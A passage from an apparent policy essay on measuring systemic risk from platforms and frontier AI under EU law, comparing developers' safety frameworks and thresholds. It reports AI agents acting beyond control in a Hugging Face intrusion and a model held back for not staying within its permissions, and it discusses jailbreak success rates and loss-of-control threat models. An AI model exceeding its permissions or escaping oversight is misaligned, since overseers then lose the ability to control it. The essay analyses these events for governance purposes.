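How rare systemic events are depends on the type of harm. The second premise is largely false for biased models and unsafe products, which hurt people every day, so an assessor can count cases without waiting for a catastrophe.

The argument is much stronger for biological attacks or a model that escapes human control. Assessors could study near misses instead, such as the intrusion into Hugging Face, but they can estimate the rate of disasters this way only if they know what proportion of near misses turn into disasters. Thirty near misses suggest about three disasters if the proportion is 1 in 10, but only 0.003 if it is 1 in 10,000. Near misses are therefore much more useful for finding out which safeguards failed than for estimating the probability of a disaster.

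Europe holds many elections, but even more of them would not solve the problem of checking a risk measure, because each result has many causes and nobody can rerun an election without the recommender system. Companies can come closer by experimenting on their own users. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some of about 23,000 Facebook users a chronological feed in place of the ranked one. After three months they found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. Critics later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking during the experiment, so the comparison may not represent normal conditions.

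Such experiments also have to be enormous to detect effects that could decide a close election. In a simple comparison where about half of the people support a candidate, detecting a shift of 0.3 percentage points would take roughly 440,000 people in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.003^2} \approx 436{,}000.$$

A large platform has enough users for such an experiment. But if viral videos lead television channels to interview the candidate, voters in both groups will see the interviews, and the experiment will miss that part of the effect. Experiments therefore make it easier to measure effects on individual users, but leave the effect on the whole election uncertain.

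### Data in the companies' hands

In *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Rachel Griffin argues that when companies manage risks under the law, everyone else comes to depend on information from those companies. Companies can then influence what others regard as a risk. A platform that publishes detailed figures on fake accounts and none on compulsive use will probably attract more research on fake accounts.

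This is the easiest of the five obstacles to remove, because legislators can order companies to hand over data. Supervisors required banks to report the Basel indicators. The EU has already given researchers a way to get platform data under Article 40 of the DSA, and the Commission can demand documents from AI developers. Outsiders can also test many models without the developer's help, as EuroSafeAI has done.

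Even with generous access to data, companies could not hand over measurements they never made, and regulators who have not decided what counts as systemic risk would not know which measurements to order. The definition also affects who gets access. Oliver Marsh explains in Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Systemic Risks Under the Digital Services Act* that researchers who apply under Article 40 have to show that their work contributes to understanding or reducing systemic risks. He wants regulators to interpret the term broadly when they judge these applications. If they recognised only effects on the whole EU, for example, they might refuse data to someone studying one regional election, and lose evidence that could have improved the definition.

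### Methods that go out of date

Statistical offices have measured prices for more than a century, although shops keep changing what they sell. When they replace old products in the basket, they compare the old and new baskets over the same period so that they can link the two into one series. AI testers could do something similar. Suppose last year's model scored 95% on a test that has become too easy. The testers write a harder test, on which last year's model scores 40% and this year's scores 60%. They can measure progress by comparing these two scores, but not by comparing 60% with the 95% from the easier test.

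This works only if the old model is still available and both tests measure the same kind of ability. When a product poses a new kind of danger, such as hundreds of agents working together, there may be no earlier score to compare. Reviews every three years, as in Basel, would also be far too slow for a field where developers release new models every few months. Jackson and colleagues think progress will depend partly on institutions that can maintain and update risk models over time. A common method is still possible despite the speed of change, but keeping it current would take a lot of work.

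### Choosing what counts as a risk

Even if all five premises were true, they would not fully explain why there is no common method. The Basel score shows that a method can be accepted by agreement as well as by proof, but the technology sector has no body with the Basel Committee's authority and narrow purpose.

Griffin gives a reason to expect more conflict over such an agreement in technology. She argues that assessors can define a risk only in relation to interests or goals that someone wants to protect, so deciding what counts as a risk is political. Her main example is disinformation, which the DSA mentions only in the recitals, as an example of things to consider. According to Griffin, it became a central systemic risk through years of work by politicians, journalists, academics and civil-society groups. In February 2025 a code on disinformation became the first official code of conduct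 under the DSA. Researchers still disagree about how common disinformation is online, whether it changes political behaviour, and whether fact-checking helps.

The choice of frame affects who has to change. If distrust of politicians is a risk that platforms create, the remedy is better moderation, but if people distrust politicians for good reasons, moderation is the wrong remedy and may protect politicians from criticism. At the start of the war in Gaza, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton publicly urged platforms to remove more disinformation and content related to Hamas. Civil-society groups objected that he was encouraging companies to suppress political speech, and more precise measurement of disinformation would not have settled that disagreement.

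Griffin's argument does not imply that every measurement is arbitrary. Two people with opposite politics can agree that a video reached 4 million users and still disagree about whether those views should be treated as harm.

### How much discretion the law delegates

Palumbo raises a constitutional concern about laws that tell companies to protect "civic discourse" without defining it. The companies then have to decide what the term means and how much free expression to give up for it. A platform might restrict false but legal posts before an election, based only on its own judgement of the risk. Palumbo calls such powers "quasi-regulatory" because in the EU they usually belong to legislatures and public authorities. Companies also have a commercial interest in what they decide.

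The *Meroni* doctrine, which comes from a 1950s EU court judgment, limits how far the EU's legislature can delegate its powers, so that political choices stay with the legislature. Palumbo argues that lawyers need to examine whether the DSA or the AI Act breaks this rule, but he does not claim that either does. He is also concerned that the Commission can influence companies' decisions in ways that are not always public. A user whose post disappears may then not know whether the company or the Commission was responsible, which makes it harder to know whom to challenge.

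Other lawyers read the DSA more narrowly. Palumbo cites Martin Husovec's view that Articles 34 and 35 cannot require companies to introduce new restrictions on particular kinds of legal content. The EU's courts have not ruled on this. Husovec's reading would limit what the Commission can demand, but Palumbo replies that companies may still restrict legal posts voluntarily, and that even neutral changes to ranking can affect what people are able to say to others.

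A detailed common method would shift some discretion from companies to whoever wrote the method. I-CONnect's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* describes companies and the Commission as managing systemic risks together, and finds that this raises concerns about legitimacy and democratic decision-making. If the Commission decided how much weight to give false claims relative to free speech, it would be making much the same political choice that worries Palumbo when a company makes it.

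### Making value choices visible

A shared procedure cannot make these choices go away, but it can force people to state them. Suppose a platform tests a change to its ranking. Each week the change prevents 2 million views of false claims about how to vote, and wrongly reduces the reach of 300,000 legitimate posts. The change does more good than harm only if the harm of one wrongly demoted post is less than that of

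$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{300{,}000} \approx 6.7$$

views of a false claim. One assessor may put it at 2 views and another at 50, so they will reach opposite conclusions from the same figures. If both have to publish their weights, readers can find out that they disagree about values and not about the facts. With ratings of "medium" and "low", nobody could tell.

Griffin's article partly supports this reply. She accepts that the DSA's rules on transparency, consultation and data access can give outsiders a way to contest companies' decisions, but warns that outsiders will do so on very unequal terms because companies have far more money, data and expertise. Palumbo also suggests that transparency and public participation could become part of the method.

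A form can also hide choices. If it has a line for false claims but none for wrongly demoted posts, its designers made the most important judgement when they left out the second harm. Showing how each harm is weighted helps only if outsiders can also challenge the list of harms.

### One method, one for each harm, or several

Many people want a standard soon because, as Jackson and colleagues write, regulators without one have only qualitative descriptions and competing approaches. INSEAD Knowledge argues that imperfect rules that improve over time are much better than none, although it prefers broad principles to detailed rules. The four criteria of Hacker and colleagues come closest to a general method, but they have no numerical limits, so none of these proposals provides one score for every harm. The case for starting now is strongest for shared definitions and data, and much weaker for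 a single total, which would have to measure terrorist attacks, children's lost sleep and damage to elections in the same unit.

Another answer is to build one method for each kind of harm. Jackson and colleagues mostly do this, limiting their paper to cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and parts of the loss-of-control problem. They leave out job losses and biased algorithms. Loi's *Making sense of the Digital Services Act* set out a method for risks to democracy that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch planned to use as a benchmark for judging platforms' assessments. Specialised methods can use the best evidence in their field, such as test purchases for unsafe goods. Their main weakness is that a safeguard against one harm can increase another. Checking every user's age may protect children but reduce everyone's privacy, and two separate methods provide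 no way to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

Loi later argued for keeping several methods. In *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks ensures flexibility and transparency*, Marsh and Loi (2025) do not expect research to produce a clear consensus on topics such as "election interference". They also make the clearest argument against standardising early, which is that companies and researchers could optimise for the chosen metric instead of good outcomes. For example, if regulators judged platforms by the number of user complaints, a platform could improve its score by hiding the complaint button.

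The proposal has two tracks. On the research track, almost any sound approach is welcome, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (a Commission body that studies platforms' algorithms) and the Board collect the results and assess their quality. On the compliance track, regulators use a standard process to decide whether a company's assessment is good enough. A company may choose its own method but has to explain the choice and why its conclusions differ from others in the collection. Outsiders can use the same collection to challenge the company.

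This avoids locking in a bad method, but it lets companies choose whichever method gives the lowest estimate of their risk. If five equally good methods had independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the lowest of the five estimates would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations below the truth. A company that always picked the lowest would understate its risk without ever using a bad method. Regulators could limit this by requiring every company to run one simple reference method alongside its own and publish both results.

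Whether to adopt a single method probably depends on the harm. When people agree on what counts as a failure and a second team can repeat the observation, as with unsafe chargers or hiring software that rejects women, a single method is possible and waiting has little benefit. For elections, the convergence problem is a good reason to keep several methods and require companies to report them in the same way.

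### What the standards bodies are doing

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on standards for the AI Act since the Commission requested them in 2023. If the EU endorses such a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply. The 2023 request concerned high-risk systems, such as hiring software, not the systemic risks of general-purpose models. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management. The Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems partly because the standards were late.

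The AI Act also provides for standards on general-purpose models, and lets developers rely on the Code of Practice until a standard exists. For platforms, Article 44 of the DSA requires the Commission to support voluntary standards on subjects that include audits and the protection of minors. The list of subjects does not include a method for assessing systemic risk.

An international network of public AI institutes is working on the narrower problem of getting comparable results from the same tests. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, and changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested models together, first in a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 and later in exercises that covered ten languages and AI agents. This is the field's most direct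 work on reliability because it can show how much a result depends on who runs the test. The network cannot bind developers, and its exercises measure what models do but not the likelihood of harm.

Reporting templates have advanced further. Since 2025 the EU has required platforms to collect figures on content moderation in a common format, and the first reports in that format were due in early 2026. Readers can use them to compare how many posts two platforms removed and how many of those removals they reversed. The format does not cover the yearly risk assessments, where companies still choose their own scales. In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary framework in which AI developers answer the same questions about how they identify and manage risks. They answer mostly in prose, so two companies can complete every section without giving readers any figures to compare.

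## What the absence of a method means for frontier models

Developers of frontier models release new ones every few months, so they cannot wait for a common method and have written their own frameworks. Each framework lists a few dangerous abilities, sets levels for them, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a level.

These private documents now help companies comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company meets the EU's Code of Practice and California's law, calls the company's own Preparedness Framework the foundation. It uses "systemic" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic ones.

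OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a higher threshold than California does. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion. An attack that killed 500 people would meet California's definition but fall below the harm OpenAI had in mind when it set its levels. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

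### Three thresholds for biological weapons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help people with modest skills or resources. Anthropic's is in the policy it adopted in February 2026, and Google DeepMind's is in its September 2025 framework.

| | OpenAI, "High" | Anthropic, "CB-1" | Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "Novice" actors with basic relevant training | People with a basic technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
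| How much help | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Enough to "significantly help" | Enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" |
| What it helps them do | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Make or obtain such a weapon and use it | Carry out an attack in one of the company's reference scenarios |

A model might raise a novice's chance of making a known toxin from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 but give no help with spreading it. OpenAI might well call that meaningful assistance. Anthropic could decide that the model falls short of CB-1, because the novice still can't use the toxin as a weapon. Google DeepMind would also need to know how many people try. If 100 people try each year, the model adds 0.2 successes a year, and if five try, it adds 0.01. All three companies could be right about the same model, so knowing that it has reached a threshold under one framework doesn't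 establish whether it has reached one under another.

OpenAI also compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A new model can therefore reach the High threshold even if every rival's model already gives the same help. On the level reading of the AI Act, the same model might pose no systemic risk, because it is no more dangerous than its predecessors.

### A proposal for shared thresholds

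On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed thresholds for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, its perplexity is

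$$\left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n\right)^{-1/n},$$

and lower is better.

Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate, but scores aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1 in 16. One treats the word as a single piece and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two pieces, gives each a probability of 1 in 4, and has a perplexity of 4, although it predicts the word equally well. Developers could make the scores comparable by calculating them per character of text.

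They would still have three other problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It adds that OpenAI's published values come from the company's internal code, which outsiders cannot verify. Perplexity also measures only a general ability, with no direct link to any particular harm.

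### How OpenAI judged Astra's cyber capabilities

A developer also decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had, making it the first model OpenAI had given this rating.

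A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. ("Hardened" means that the owner has added defences beyond the usual ones.)

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives much more detailed evidence than a social network's rating of "medium". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned some answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6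 Sol.

Experts at OpenAI also had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to break into the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security firm, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

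Whether this counts as Critical depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. A strict reader could object that Irregular's result is evidence against it. OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and a cautious reading seems sensible for a model that can break into a current browser. Outsiders cannot repeat the browser and operating-system tests because OpenAI has withheld the product names while the makers fix the flaws. Outsiders may be able to check more once the fixes are public.

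The decision to release the model is harder to check than the rating. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections and concluded, 25 days after its first warning, that the protections were sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework during the same weeks.

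OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol, but did not say what rate would have been too low. If attempts succeed independently, someone who makes ten has about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59), although OpenAI has other safeguards that might catch them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected that the framework's sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

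### Biological risk in Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI rated Astra High in biology as a precaution. Astra passed the company's thresholds on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be useful.

On one of the tests, whether Astra reaches the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and the threshold is 80%. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63%, and refused or only partly answered another 16. OpenAI also counted those 16 as correct, to avoid underestimating the model, which raised the score to 90%. Leaving them out, as the nonprofit SecureBio does with refusals in its own tests, gives a score of 86%.

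The thresholds in the tests for Critical in biology are closer to informed guesses. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 out of 1 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. Nobody has shown that a model can help design a dangerous virus at 0.60 but not at 0.50. The company admits that setting such thresholds is difficult and expects to change them.

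Anthropic had to make a similar judgement about Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. It found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can test how often the public version refuses dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still be able to help with them. To check Anthropic's finding, outsiders would need a version without safeguards and a rule for how much help is "significant".

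Opus 5.5 and Astra could differ widely in how dangerous they are in biology, even though each crossed its developer's lower threshold and not the higher one. The developers set their higher thresholds in different places. OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that can make a known biological threat from start to finish using laboratory equipment, with no human involved.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

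OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later cited Astra as a model the company held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

A developer can evidently act on a risk without a common method. But outsiders can check even less about an unreleased model than about a released one. They cannot tell whether the fault was serious or OpenAI was being very careful, or whether another developer would have released a model with the same results.

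More access may help. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine models inside OpenAI, including some unreleased ones. They can get training data, source code and records from its monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. They will be able to check OpenAI's evidence, but they will still have no agreed limit to compare it with.

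### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a promise to pause development if the company could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

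Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had added safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty weakened its case for asking governments and competitors to act.

Critics replied that a promise with such an exception does little when it matters most. Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worried that, without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that would cause alarm.

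Anthropic's argument about competition would hold even if everyone could measure the risk perfectly, whereas the argument about uncertain tests depends on the risk being hard to measure. The second argument is more troubling for anyone who relies on thresholds, because a threshold can trigger a response only if people can tell when a model has crossed it.

OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. To apply this exception, OpenAI would have to compare its safeguards with the other developer's, which is hard without a common measure.

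Anthropic can still pause voluntarily under the new policy. According to InfoCom, the company later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

### What the AI Office would have to prove

The AI Act requires developers to test with tools that reflect the state of the art, and the Code of Practice requires its signatories to use state-of-the-art risk modelling. To fine a developer because its assessment fell short, the AI Office would probably have to establish three things:

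1. what the state of the art was on the day of the assessment;
2. that the developer's method was worse than that, and not just different;
3. that the developer was at least negligent.

The first would be the hardest. A developer could point to the lack of consensus that Jackson and colleagues found. It could also show that a competitor uses the same method, or that the better method appeared only after the release.

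A defence based on common practice doesn't always succeed. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly had none, but the court found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. EU courts need not follow American negligence law, but a regulator could make a similar argument about an obvious precaution that the whole industry neglects.

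The judges in the tugboat case could at least put a price on the cargo. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $40 million and might prevent an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. The testing is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of the attack by at least 0.4 percentage points. The AI Office's expert might estimate the reduction at 2 points and the developer's expert at 0.05, and neither has an accepted method to prove the other wrong.

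The AI Office can more easily show that a developer broke one of the Code's specific rules, departed from its own framework, or ignored a known fault in a test. OpenAI has now published its doubts about ExploitBench, so a developer that relied on that test alone would struggle to claim that nobody could have known about its weaknesses. Each such admission makes it slightly clearer which methods fall short of the state of the art.

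### Duties that need no measure of risk

Much of the AI Act and the Code can work without an agreed measure.

| Duty | What an official can check | Is a measure of risk needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | What happened, and when the company knew and reported it | No |
| Keep documents | Whether they are complete and match the company's records | No |
| Protect the model from theft | Encryption, access rights, results of attempted break-ins | Partly, to decide how much protection is enough |
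| Test the model | Time allowed, versions tested, samples of the results | Partly, to decide whether the tests were the right ones |
| Judge that the risk is acceptable | The reasons the company gave | Yes |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently | The harm expected with and without the safeguards | Yes |

For example, the Code gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and an official can check from the dates whether they met the deadline.

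Courts may also prefer to examine what a company did. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A judge can hear evidence about these incidents without deciding how large the systemic risk was.

These duties are valuable, but a developer could report every incident on time, keep perfect records, secure its model well and still release something far too dangerous. *Safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, are one attempt to address this problem. Engineers already write them in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats them as an aspiration for frontier AI, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability and make it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation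 or nuclear power.

### Flexibility and the risks that are hard to test

One benefit of having no fixed method is that developers can replace outdated tests more easily. OpenAI used two tests to judge whether a model was High in cybersecurity, but has retired them because its models now do too well on them. It was free to replace them, which would have been harder if a law had required them.

The same freedom lets a company choose which risks to look for. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that tests can measure the relevant ability. In 2025 it moved nuclear weapons to a lower category, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information. That limit on research doesn't make a nuclear attack less harmful, but OpenAI also cited physical obstacles, such as getting the material.

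OpenAI also placed "long-range autonomy" in the framework's lower category. This is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI put it there because it thought it did not yet understand well enough how the harm would come about. Its agents did something close to that at Hugging Face 15 months later. The framework still addressed the danger by requiring safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour once the model was rated High in a closely tracked category.

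OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, arguing that it doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and often needs society-wide remedies. thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* calls this argument "entirely unpersuasive", since a partly social remedy does not free the company from its share of the work. The Code limits the effect of OpenAI's choice in Europe, because it requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Without such a list, developers might spend most of their effort on the risks with the best tests, which aren't necessarily the ones that could do the most harm.

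### Whether to wait for a method or act without one

People draw opposite conclusions from the lack of a method, and neither follows from it alone. Some think rules for frontier models are premature, because regulators cannot know whether a rule reduces a risk they cannot measure. Others think the same uncertainty calls for precaution, since it prevents companies from knowing that their models are safe.

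Those who want to wait have to assume that serious harm is unlikely in the meantime or can be undone, and that better methods will arrive before it happens. This is plausible for some of the less severe effects of chatbots, which regulators can study and correct later, but much less plausible for an engineered virus. Waiting alone may not produce better methods, since researchers need data that companies might release only if the law requires it.

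Those who want precaution have to assume that the possible harm is bad enough to justify acting on weak evidence, and that the precaution won't cause comparable harm itself. Astra is a good test of the second assumption. The model found unknown flaws in widely used software, which OpenAI reported to the makers to fix. A long delay to its release would have kept the model from attackers, but also from the people who defend hospitals and banks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also slow, pause or stop legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity.

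The case for precaution is therefore strongest for measures that impose little burden and produce information, such as incident reports and access for outside evaluators. These are worth having even if the risk turns out to be small. A long ban on a useful model is justified only if there is much better evidence, or if the possible harm is so large and permanent that even a small chance of it is unacceptable.

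OpenAI tightened its controls as a precaution in August, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It could tolerate a delay of a few weeks, but according to Anews it also complained about the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September. It wants common standards so that careful developers don't lose ground to their rivals.
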